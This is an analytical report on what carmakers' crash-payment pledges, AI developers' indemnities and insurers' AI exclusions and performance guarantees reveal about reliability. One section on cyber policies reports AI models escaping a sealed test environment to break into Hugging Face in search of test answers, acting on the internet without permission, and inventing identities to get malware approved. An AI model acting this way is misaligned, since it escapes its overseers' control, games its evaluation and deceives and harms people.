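| XPeng, 2025 | Several driving and parking functions | One year for 239 yuan | 1 million yuan | Yes |
| Huawei, June 2026 | Parking, city and motorway navigation | One to three years | Unclear | Unclear |

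The account of the parking pledge as lasting for the car's life comes from a blogger's post, 汽车显微镜's *比亚迪全球首创智驾双兜底 真敢赔!* (2026).

XPeng's price of 239 yuan is a poor guide to its accident rate. If a typical payout were 500 yuan, that price would be enough to pay nearly half of its customers every year.

### The first reported city-driving claim

BYD had a claim within a day or so of the announcement. Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* (2026) reconstructs it.

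1. On the evening of 29 May, a Denza Z9GT, from BYD's premium brand, was driving through Shenzhen with city navigation on. Its owner, Ms Chen, had installed the 5.0 software and activated the cover. Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that she had passed the test on BYD's app that the company requires before first use.
2. The car scraped the vehicle in front. The system made no attempt at emergency avoidance. Chen braked during the collision, and the car then asked her to take over.
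3. Chen contacted BYD. Its procedure requires owners to notify their insurer as well, but to hold off on any insurance payment.
4. A BYD dealer inspects the car, which normally takes 24 to 48 hours. If BYD blames the driver, the ordinary insurance claim goes ahead. If it blames the system, BYD pays and the owner withdraws the insurance claim.
5. By the afternoon of 30 May, BYD had accepted the claim. It agreed to cover the direct losses, apparently including a protective film on the bodywork.

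Chen's braking made this a useful test of the terms, because BYD could have argued that she had taken control or should have braked sooner, but it didn't. XPeng handles the same problem with a fixed rule that extends cover for its driving functions until five seconds after they disengage. Without such a rule, a driver who brakes just before a crash could lose cover for trying to prevent it.

The case is still weak evidence of how BYD will treat other owners. Chen had posted about the crash on social media the day after the launch, so refusing to pay would have brought BYD very bad publicity. The damage was also minor, whereas a fatal crash with conflicting evidence about what the driver was doing would give BYD far more reason to contest a claim.

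An independent record of many claims would be better evidence. The Shanghai Motor Vehicle Inspection Center runs a system that checks vehicle logs and dashcam footage for three car brands, which Gasgoo does not name. In 2025 it issued more than 500 reports and approved 95% of claims. The system covers 180,000 vehicles, or roughly 3 reports per 1,000 vehicles. The centre did not disclose why it rejected the other 5%, and the high approval rate could mean that owners with doubtful cases never applied. These payouts cast doubt on descriptions of Chen's case as the first in which a Chinese carmaker paid for an accident with Level 2 assistance.

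### Did parking use rise from 21% to 93%?

BYD says its parking pledge raised use of the feature from 21% to 93%, according to Electrek's *BYD will pay for crashes on its FSD competitor* (2026). Many outlets have repeated the figure, including Gizmodo in *China's BYD Is Offering to Pay for Some Crashes*, but it does not fit well with BYD's earlier statements.

| When BYD gave the figure | Use before the pledge | Use after the pledge |
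|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | 30–40% | Over 60% |
| 21 May 2026 | Not given | 86% |
| 28 May 2026 | 21% | 93% |

The first row comes from KrASIA's *BYD says it will stay the course on assisted and smart driving*, which quotes Yang Dongsheng, the head of BYD's technology research institute, less than three weeks after the pledge. Yang also gave the 86% figure, at a conference in Shanghai. EVMagz reports it as the share of owners who use the parking feature, while ArenaEV's *BYD claims assisted driving slashes accident rates by over 80%* reports it as a share of parking attempts. These measures can differ widely. If every owner used the feature once a month and otherwise parked by hand, the first would be 100% and the second perhaps 2%.

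The figures may all be correct if BYD changed how it defined use. Use probably rose, since each version shows a large increase. But BYD was also updating its parking software in the summer of 2025, and the number of its cars with the feature grew from 1 million to more than 3 million by the following May. Better software and new owners who were keener to use the feature could explain some of the increase. To isolate the pledge's effect, BYD would need to publish weekly use, defined the same way throughout, for cars that had the feature before July 2025 and whose software did not change.

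A big increase in use weakens the pledge as evidence of reliability. The more a seller gains from a pledge, the higher the failure rate at which it breaks even, and BYD gains more customers using a feature it wants to sell and more data from their driving. Use measures drivers' trust, but they may trust the software or only BYD's promise to pay.

### Are the pledges mainly marketing?

BYD is open about its commercial motive. Wang said the main obstacle to selling driver assistance was that people did not dare to use it. BYD made the pledge soon after its steepest fall in quarterly profit since 2020, according to Zhang, Park and Li (2026) in *BYD Steps up Push of 'God's Eye' Assisted Driving System*.

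A pledge made for commercial reasons is still informative if a seller with a much worse system would have lost money on it. A rough calculation suggests that BYD's city pledge is evidence only that its system is not very bad. Gasgoo reports that the insurer PICC put the average loss per vehicle in assisted-driving accidents at 47,000 yuan in 2025. At 3 qualifying accidents per 1,000 cars a year, roughly the Shanghai rate, BYD would pay about 140 yuan per car. It charges 12,000 yuan, or about $1,770, to add the B version of God's Eye. If half of that is profit, one extra sale for every 43 cars covered would pay for the pledge. With five times as many accidents, BYD would need one extra sale for every 9 cars, which a popular guarantee might well bring in.

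The Shanghai rate comes from other brands and may include parking scrapes, so the true cost could be several times higher or lower. The pledge also sets no limit on payments. A faulty update could cause similar accidents in thousands of cars before BYD corrected it, and the pledge would have been reckless if BYD thought this likely. Still, BYD can refuse claims, and the pledge covers each car for only a year.

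BYD's next decisions should be more informative than the launch. It extended the guarantee to city driving after ten months of paying parking claims, so those claims were presumably not ruinous. If it renews the city pledge on the same terms in 2027, it will have seen a year of claims. Adding motorway driving would be stronger evidence than repeating the parking pledge, because crashes at high speed do more damage.

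Huawei's cover already includes motorway driving. On 22 June 2026 its driving-system subsidiary announced up to three years of cover for people buying its premium package from 1 July, and one year for earlier buyers, as 第一财经日报's *跟进比亚迪，华为宣布兜底* (2026) reports. The package's price after carmakers' subsidies rose at the same time, from 12,000 to 15,000 yuan. BYD's upgrade had earlier cost 9,900 yuan. Both companies blamed expensive memory chips for their price rises, but customers may be paying for some of their "free" cover.

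功夫AUTO's *智驾"敢兜底"这三个字，到底值多少钱？* (2026) argues that, with Huawei and BYD both offering guarantees, any carmaker that does not follow is admitting it dare not answer for its system. In Grossman's theory, buyers likewise assume the worst of a seller that stays silent. But real carmakers have other reasons not to offer a guarantee. According to 出行百人会's *比亚迪的「兜底」，跟智驾险不一样？* (2026), a few serious injuries could bankrupt a small company but would hardly affect BYD, which also owns an insurance company. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence that a carmaker doubts its system when the carmaker is rich and has a large fleet.

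So far, BYD's pledges have given outsiders little lead time, because the company released safety figures at about the same time. The parking pledge came five weeks before Li's one-in-a-million figure. In May 2026, a week before the city pledge, Yang said that parking scrapes were about one-fiftieth as common as with human drivers, and that severe accidents, measured by airbag deployments per 10 million kilometres, were about one-sixth as common. All of these figures come from BYD. An independent study of claims involving the cars would be the proper test of whether the pledge was an early sign of reliability.

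### Why carmakers withdrew from Level 3

Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the updated S-Class. Its spokesman said the system offered customers little benefit and that a much more useful one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation, which requires it to certify a Level 3 system state by state. Dnistran adds that the system was very expensive to build.

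A company with an embarrassing crash record would probably have given similar reasons, so the explanation needs checking against what other carmakers did. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series because demand is too low to make it profitable, and that Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025. Three companies with separate systems are unlikely to have found serious safety faults at about the same time, but all three faced high costs and weak demand. In Europe, these systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h.

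Liability was part of the cost, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that the systems crashed too often. If Mercedes had a 70% chance of withdrawing an unsafe system and a 60% chance of withdrawing a safe one that few people wanted, the withdrawal should raise a forecaster's odds that the system was unsafe by only about a sixth.

The withdrawals do show a different limitation, which is that the systems regularly deactivate. S&P Global mentions this as one reason customers were disappointed. A system that hands control back to the driver whenever it rains may have an excellent crash record and still be unreliable for someone who wants to read on the way to work.

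Mercedes's replacement, a Level 2 system called MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles city streets and heavy traffic, which are much harder than a motorway queue, but the driver remains responsible. Mercedes was therefore prepared to accept liability for an easy task but not for the hard one it now sells help with. According to WardsAuto, the new system lacks the backup steering, braking and power that Level 3 requires, so Mercedes may doubt the hardware's ability to survive a fault as much as the software's ability to drive safely.

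A carmaker would give a clearer warning if it stopped covering a function but kept selling it, because weak demand for the function could not explain that decision. If BYD lets its city cover lapse in 2027 and still charges 12,000 yuan for the system, the most likely explanations will be that claims cost more than it expected or that the guarantee no longer brings in enough sales.

### Tesla's refusal and its settlements

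Tesla sells FSD as a supervised system, and the owner's manual states that the driver is responsible for the car's speed and control whether or not FSD is on. Electrek asks why Tesla will not make the same promise as BYD when its cars have driven 10 billion miles using FSD.

American courts may partly explain why Tesla has not promised to pay for accidents. The $243 million Miami award over an Autopilot crash would cover about 35,000 accidents at PICC's average of 47,000 yuan. Two carmakers with equally safe systems could therefore make opposite decisions about such a promise in the two countries. The lack of a promise from Tesla is more informative in China, where it charges 64,000 yuan for its system and competes directly with BYD, but Zhang and colleagues noted in May that Tesla was still waiting for full approval of its most advanced features there.

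Tesla pays for some crashes after people sue it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla settled, on secret terms, a case over the death of Johna Story. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit her in 2023 while she was helping direct traffic on an Arizona highway, where drivers had already crashed in blinding sun glare.

Such a settlement does not show that Tesla thought FSD was at fault. A company with a 10% chance of losing a $243 million verdict would save money on average by settling for anything below $24 million, even before counting legal costs. It might also settle to keep internal documents out of a public trial. Better evidence was available long before the settlement. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 and intensified it in 2026, after finding more crashes in which FSD failed to detect that its cameras' view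 was impaired or warned the driver too late. An undisclosed payment adds almost nothing to those findings, which describe a specific weakness.

### When the law already requires payment

A voluntary promise loses its value as a signal where the law requires the same payment. Suppose a pledge would cost a safe carmaker $50 per car and an unsafe one $500. If a new law makes both pay those amounts anyway, the pledge adds no cost for either, so both may as well advertise it.

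Britain has a scheme of this kind. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer that compensates people hurt by a car that was driving itself can recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes licensed companies answer for how their cars drive, and it requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. A carmaker that repeated Volvo's 2015 promise in Britain would mostly be restating these duties, apart from any commitment to pay insurers without a dispute.

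Under the Act, the useful evidence comes from an earlier decision, which is whether to apply for authorisation. A carmaker that doubts its system can avoid the new liability by selling it as driver assistance, so outsiders can learn something from which companies apply and for what kinds of road. They will have to wait, because the government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Auto Express' *BYD will pay out if your autonomous car crashes itself* noted in May 2026 that only Level 2 driving was legal in Britain, apart from trials.

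China may also replace carmakers' pledges with insurance. Its financial regulator announced in March 2026 that it was developing insurance for cars from Level 2 to Level 4, under which the insurer would pay first and recover the money afterwards. 慧保天下 expects outside experts to determine fault. BYD's pledge would then matter less to customers, but the insurers' prices might reveal more about its cars.

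### AI developers' copyright promises

Companies that sell language models also promise to pay for some failures. In late 2023, four of them offered to indemnify business customers against copyright claims, meaning they would defend the customers and pay the resulting judgments or settlements. Their terms for wrong answers are quite different. The right-hand column of the table describes terms from 2023 to 2025.

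| Developer | Copyright promise to business customers | Terms on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2023, if the customer keeps the built-in filters on | Consumer chatbot is "for entertainment purposes only" |
| Google | October 2023, for training data and output, but not deliberate infringement | Users should not rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice |
| OpenAI | November 2023, for ChatGPT Enterprise and customers building on its models | Liability to consumers capped at $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
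| Anthropic | December 2023, for authorised use and the resulting output | Liability to businesses capped at 12 months' fees |

Anthropic's commercial terms cap its liability, but the cap does not apply to its indemnity for copyright claims. A business that pays $50,000 a year could therefore be fully covered for a $10 million copyright judgment. But if it lost $10 million because of a false answer, it could recover at most $50,000, and probably nothing, since it has agreed to check factual claims before relying on them.

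The promises may mean that developers trust their models not to copy but do not trust them to be right, though other explanations also fit. Developers choose the training data and build the filters, so they can prevent copying more cheaply than customers can, and Priest's investment theory predicts that they would cover it. Copyright owners were also already suing the developers directly, so helping a customer defend the same legal position adds less to their costs than it would to a stranger's. But customers decide whether to use an answer for a pub quiz or a drug dose, so a developer that paid for every error would be insuring decisions it could not see.

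The indemnities also do not help distinguish between developers. All four appeared within about four months, when many businesses were worried about copyright and no seller wanted to be without one. Nor could customers use them to predict the developers' own legal troubles. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over pirated copies of their books. The case concerned how the company had obtained the books, which its promise to customers did not cover.

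Refunds under a modest accuracy guarantee would cost an AI developer little. Someone who pays $20 a month and asks 1,000 questions a year pays 24 cents per answer. If 1% of the answers are wrong, refunding them would cost $2.40 a year, or 1% of the subscription, so the cost of refunds alone doesn't explain why they aren't a standard term. However, checking each complaint would cost far more than 24 cents, and some users would report good answers as bad. A missing guarantee is therefore weak evidence of a high error rate. It is stronger evidence for tasks where anyone can easily check the answer, such as whether a quoted court case exists.

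### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

A company that deploys a chatbot may have to pay even when the chatbot's developer does not. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to another page of the site, which said that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

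Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and found that the airline had negligently misinformed a customer. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The Air Canada ruling does not bind other courts, and one wrong answer cannot show how often the chatbot erred. The airline's defence is not evidence of a high error rate either, since it concerned a single small claim. But the case helps in interpreting later pledges. If a deployer is already liable to its customers for false statements on its website, its promise to "stand behind" its chatbot adds little. A developer's promise to reimburse the deployer would add much more, because the usual liability caps leave most of that loss with the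 deployer.

Some sellers give up revenue when their AI fails. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023, charging 99 cents for each resolved conversation and nothing for the rest. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so someone who believed a false answer about bereavement fares and closed the window would count as a success. Even when Intercom recognises a failure, it loses only 99 cents, however much the mistake costs its client.

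Tax software comes closer to a guarantee of correct answers. Intuit promises to pay the penalties and interest a customer is charged because of a calculation error in TurboTax. It does not pay the tax itself or cover mistakes in the figures the customer entered. An outsider can redo the calculation, and the customer still has a reason to enter the right numbers. An AI developer could offer similar terms for arithmetic or quotations long before it could do so for medical advice. The first tasks it covered would show where it considered its model most dependable.

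## Insurers' exclusions of AI losses

A business whose AI developer won't pay for wrong answers may still be covered by its ordinary insurance, because most insurers wrote their policies without mentioning AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can use to remove that cover. An insurer may use them because it thinks AI fails too often, but insurers also have several other reasons to do so.

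### Why insurers want to end silent cover

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that commercial general liability (CGL), professional liability and cyber policies have covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded those losses. CGL is the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurers have not charged for the risk they take on through this "silent" cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a February report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found that CGL insurers do not model or price AI risks. An expert quoted by Insurance Times was certain that the usual definition of a computer system in cyber policies includes generative AI, whether or not insurers intended it. Insurers are wary of silent AI cover because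 they have already paid for silent cyber losses such as those from NotPetya.

Silent cover is also unreliable for customers. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, reported in *Policy wordings written for ‘pre-AI world’*, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of the AI-related claims.

An insurer can end silent cover by explicitly covering AI and charging for it, or by excluding it. An exclusion doesn't necessarily mean the insurer considers AI unreliable. Commercial general liability policies have long excluded most car accidents because businesses insure their cars separately, and some insurers may likewise want to move AI losses into policies designed for them. But ordinary licensed insurers still offered contractors no such policy in the summer of 2026, according to *The AI clause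 that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

### The ISO forms and Berkley's wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American CGL insurers build on. It published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy. The table compares ISO's three main forms with exclusions that the insurers W. R. Berkley and Hamilton wrote themselves.

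| Exclusion | Type of policy | Claims it removes | AI it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Generative |
| ISO CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury only | Generative |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Injury or damage from goods sold or work finished | Generative |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim based on actual or alleged use of AI, and claims about AI disclosures or regulation | Almost any |
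| Hamilton's exclusion | Liability | Any claim "in any way involving" generative AI | Generative, with ChatGPT and others as examples |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, invasion of privacy and some copying of other people's advertising ideas.

Big "I", a trade association for independent insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. The word "responses" could cause disputes. Lyons gives the example of a vision system on a production line that passes thousands of defective parts. An insurer might call each pass a response, while the manufacturer would say the system creates nothing.

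That argument is harder to make under Berkley's definition. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* explains that the definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that would include a spam filter or a credit-scoring system.

The ISO forms do not apply to many of the most common AI failures. If a chatbot misstates a refund policy, the customer loses money but suffers no injury or property damage, so a CGL policy would usually not pay even without the exclusion. An insurer can therefore attach CG 40 47 without judging how often chatbots make that kind of error. Berkley's exclusion applies to professional mistakes, but it also removes cover for claims that a company misled investors about its AI. A shareholder could bring such a claim even if the AI had never made an error.

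An exclusion may apply even when AI had little to do with the loss. Rosanes reports that a contractor who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover under CG 40 47 for a later claim on the whole project. However, Policyholder Pulse, a law blog for insurance customers, notes that judges interpret exclusions narrowly and may refuse to apply one that would leave a policy almost worthless. If a lawsuit involves both AI and ordinary mistakes, the insurer may still have to defend the policyholder against the whole suit.

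### How many policies contain an exclusion?

Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, and every state except Minnesota had at least one. "In force" means only that an insurer may use the form, so the figure does not count policies. Rosanes (2026) repeats the 2,369 figure under the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, which wrongly equates filings with policies.

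If each record is one form filed in one state, 4,078 records are equivalent to about 80 forms filed nationwide. An insurer would add the same number of records whether it added its form to every policy or never used it. The count also leaves out surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file their forms, so it could understate the use of exclusions as easily as overstate it.

An insurer can file an exclusion form just to have it available. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may save for their riskiest customers. Some insurers file early because states take different amounts of time to approve a form. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, but one of the largest, AIG, said it had no current plans to use its own.

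State regulators have rarely objected to these exclusions. They approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to reporting by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, reported that regulators approved only about 41% of requests in early 2026 but rejected fewer than 1%. If the rest were still pending, regulators had approved about 98% of the requests they had decided. They rejected some forms for being too broad or defining terms vaguely, so approving a form is a judgement about its wording rather than about AI.

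Nobody appears to have published a count of the policies with an exclusion. In July, Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo would gain customers if that happened, and AIG's decision is one reason to doubt the prediction. Even insurers that decide to use a form on every policy usually add it only when each policy renews, so a customer who renewed in June 2026 might not receive an exclusion approved in July until a year later.

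### Cyber policies after the summer of 2026

Cyber insurers had a more direct reason to reconsider their policy wording. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had obtained credentials and moved through its internal systems for most of four days. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models. According to Allen, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safeguards off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the test answers.

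Meta disclosed a similar escape in early August. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 10 of 122 safety test runs, models from OpenAI or Anthropic had acted on the real internet without permission. One model invented identities to persuade a person to approve a software update that concealed malware.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing and adapting their policies by late August. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access. But if a company gives an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses, the agent might exploit one and expose customer data. The company would then have a loss with no outside hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access, so its policy might not cover it. Coverage may also be unclear if the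 policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor.

Most of these insurers were clarifying that cover would continue, not excluding AI. QBE said it would still pay when AI led to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover. Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions for cases where one model's failure harmed many companies, or where an agent worked as designed but made an expensive decision.

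These reactions are weak evidence about the agents that businesses use. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test that led to the break-in, and the reported incidents caused no substantial damage. The insurers were also responding to public disclosures. Verisk confirmed on 10 July, 11 days before OpenAI's admission, that ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents. But Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that AI had largely run an espionage campaign, so Verisk needed no private information to worry about agents.

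### Other reasons to exclude AI

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon argues that insurers can bear a large loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Greater reliability might not persuade insurers to cover such losses, because a single fault could still affect many customers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and three model providers share 80% of them equally. A fault at one provider would affect about 2,700 customers. If each lost $100,000, the insurer would owe about $270 million, compared with $50 million for a large loss at one customer.

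Suppose the provider improves its testing, and the chance of such a fault falls from one in 20 a year to one in 100. The insurer's expected loss falls from $13.5 million to $2.7 million a year. But to be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, it still needs $270 million for this fault alone. An insurer without that much capital would exclude the fault in both cases, so nobody could tell from the exclusion that the risk had fallen.

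Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover much more AI risk, but for now they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider. They point out that insurers can't enforce this exclusion without logs that show where a failure began. An insurer that can't tell a provider's fault from a customer's own mistake may prefer to exclude both.

Unclear law is another reason for caution. No leading court case yet shows how judges will interpret AI exclusions, a defence lawyer told Carrier Management. The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to Testudo. A third of the cases were patent, copyright and privacy claims, which a company can face even when its AI gives correct answers. AI use grew faster, by roughly 350% a year in Trout and colleagues' usage index, which would mean that lawsuits per unit of use fell by almost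 half. That comparison is rough, because people often sue long after the event.

Insurers also lack the data to set a price. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk. It identified the largest possible loss, the average size of a loss, and customers' private knowledge of their own risk as the main obstacles. Allen's opening summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss, but Allen's detailed account agrees with the Geneva Association's. The difference matters because frequency is the criterion closest to reliability, and the Geneva Association's findings suggest that insurers worry more about the size of AI losses than about how often they happen.

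Big "I" reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings Insuraviews studied, with Liberty Mutual and AXA making almost 28%. Insuraviews attributed the pattern to ISO's influence and coordinated drafting. Insurers that file the same form may not have assessed AI separately, just as cyber insurers that copied each other's prices had not made separate estimates.

If the reinsurer behind a group of policies refuses to cover AI losses, the insurer must exclude those losses too or bear their whole cost. Allen says that insurers' rules on AI are now being worked out partly in reinsurance contracts. Those contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how many exclusions began with a reinsurer.

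About 40% of the generative AI exclusions Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer has used up its basic cover. These policies also accounted for about 40% of exclusions of all kinds in Insuraviews' breakdown. Insurers that cover the top layers seem to file many exclusions whatever the risk, so the AI figure is little evidence that insurers fear very large AI losses more than frequent small ones, which would mostly cost the basic insurer.

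### Are insurers too cautious or not cautious enough?

Allen argues that insurers are retreating too far. In earlier industries, they covered customers who met conditions, such as a fire safety code, and the conditions made the activity safer. Allen says most insurers are now seeking the right to refuse cover for AI whatever precautions the customer takes. Many businesses would treat an uninsurable use of AI almost as if the government had banned it. Allen proposes federal standards that would help insurers recognise well-managed AI, shared data on incidents, and government support for catastrophic losses, like the American scheme for terrorism losses.

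Part of Allen's evidence is an analysis, based on Aon's work, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a business doesn't need every policy to cover every risk. For example, a business wouldn't expect its insurance against employment claims to pay for a patent dispute, whether or not AI caused it. Counting the risks that no policy covers would measure the gap in coverage better.

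In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. This demand does not prove that insurers are too cautious, because the extra premium may not cover the extra losses. If AI added 30% to an insurer's expected losses, for example, a customer willing to pay only 10% more would be unprofitable.

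Brokers share some of Allen's concern. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far. If that is right, insurers are mostly excluding losses they fear but have not yet had to pay.

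Trout and colleagues think underwriters are underestimating the risk. Their main evidence is the Lloyd's survey, in which nearly half the respondents thought customers managed AI adequately. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* reports that the survey took place in mid-2025 and drew 144 responses. When asked about accidents caused by self-driving vehicles, 64% thought testing reduced the risk to an acceptable level in most cases, 9% thought it adequately reduced the risk of a severe loss, and 27% called it inadequate. The association warns that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, because insurers seldom ask how customers use AI.

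In Deloitte's survey, only one business in five had a mature governance model for autonomous agents. The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two surveys covered different companies and asked different questions. For example, a firm that uses AI only to summarise documents could manage its risks adequately without any plan for autonomous agents.

The same insurer could make both mistakes, covering agents in its cyber policies without charging for them because it never asked about them, and refusing to cover a harmless writing tool under its commercial general liability policies. Allen describes insurers that know little about their customers' AI, as do Trout and colleagues. This is a reason to doubt that an exclusion, or the lack of one, reflects measured reliability.

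### Exclusions that would be informative

An exclusion is more informative when the insurer treats similar AI systems differently. Suppose an insurer covers a coding assistant but excludes a customer-service agent built on the same model. A fault in the model could affect both, so the risk of many losses at once does not easily explain the difference. The insurer may have found that the customer-service agent makes more mistakes, or that its mistakes are more expensive. A forecaster could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the insurer also excludes mistakes by human staff who do the same work.

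Insuraviews expects some insurers to adopt blanket exclusions and others to exempt AI if customers disclose its use and allow others to audit it. The second kind of exclusion could be much better evidence of unreliability if insurers test the systems and don't just collect paperwork. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurers put a blanket exclusion on 90% of unreliable systems and 80% of reliable ones. An exclusion would then raise the odds that a system is unreliable by only about an eighth. If insurers instead tested each system and excluded 60% of unreliable ones and 15% of reliable ones, an exclusion would quadruple the odds.

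A narrow exclusion can even be favorable evidence about reliability. An insurer that covers the customer's own AI errors up to a substantial limit, and excludes only faults at the model provider, has accepted the ordinary failure rate at the price it charges. It excludes provider faults because they could cause many losses at once.

An insurer that covered an AI product for two years and then excluded it may be reacting to claims, especially if it kept covering similar products. If an insurer removes an exclusion, its customers' AI may have improved, but competition may also have forced the insurer to offer broader cover. The removal is stronger evidence of improvement if the insurer still excludes other AI products, did not raise its price, and has the same reinsurance as before.

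State filings would show some of these wording changes, but not which customers have the exclusions. Large brokers see thousands of renewals and could publish the share that contain an AI exclusion, broken down by what the customer's AI does.

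## Insurance policies and performance guarantees written for AI

A business whose ordinary policies exclude AI losses can buy some of that cover back. Insurers call this affirmative cover because the policy explicitly covers AI losses. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand", according to Trout and colleagues. They describe the new products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Limits reach $50 million, and they think the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times that.

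Some of the products back performance guarantees. Others are liability policies, which pay when someone harmed by an AI system has a claim against the policyholder. A guarantee is closer to a statement about reliability, because the contract has to specify a level of performance as a number.

### How Munich Re insures a guarantee

The reinsurer Munich Re's first AI policy, in 2018, covered an anti-fraud model, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its product, aiSure, had few buyers at first, and the company formed a dedicated AI insurance team only in 2021, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022). Munich Re sells aiSure to companies that use their own AI and to vendors that want to promise customers a level of performance. For a vendor, the process has six steps.

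1. **Metric.** The vendor and the insurer choose a result they can measure. Examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* include finding 95% of defects, catching 98% of frauds, or valuing a property within 10% of its sale price.
2. **Conditions of use.** They agree on where the model works reliably. The guarantee does not apply elsewhere, as Munich Re's Michael Berger explains in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*.
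3. **Test data.** Munich Re examines how the vendor collects and labels data and how it trains, monitors and updates the model. It then compares past predictions with what happened. Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*, adds that underwriters look at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data.
4. **Chance of falling short.** From this evidence Munich Re estimates a probability distribution for the metric, which shows how likely each level of performance is. The guaranteed threshold depends on that distribution.
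5. **Price.** The premium depends on how robust the model is, meaning how likely it is to fall short and by how much.
6. **Trigger and payment.** The vendor locks the model's predictions so that nobody can alter them, and later compares them with real outcomes. The payment grows with the shortfall, which gives customers less reason to exaggerate a small failure.

In an invented example, a vendor sells a model that inspects car parts for a factory that makes 10,000 defective parts a year. In past years the model found 96% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points from year to year. The vendor guarantees that the model will find at least 95%. Each defect missed beyond that level costs the factory $2,000, so the vendor pays $200,000 for every percentage point of shortfall, up to $1 million.

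If the yearly results follow a bell curve, the model has an 11% chance of falling below 95% in a given year. Most shortfalls would be small, so the insurer expects to pay about $8,100 a year on average. The insurer adds a risk loading of $5,000 and allots 35% of the premium to expenses and profit, so the vendor pays about $20,100.

In a bad year the model finds 93.5% of the defects and misses 650. The factory bears the cost of the first 500, which the guarantee allows. The insurer pays $300,000 for the other 150.

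The next table changes the model and the guarantee.

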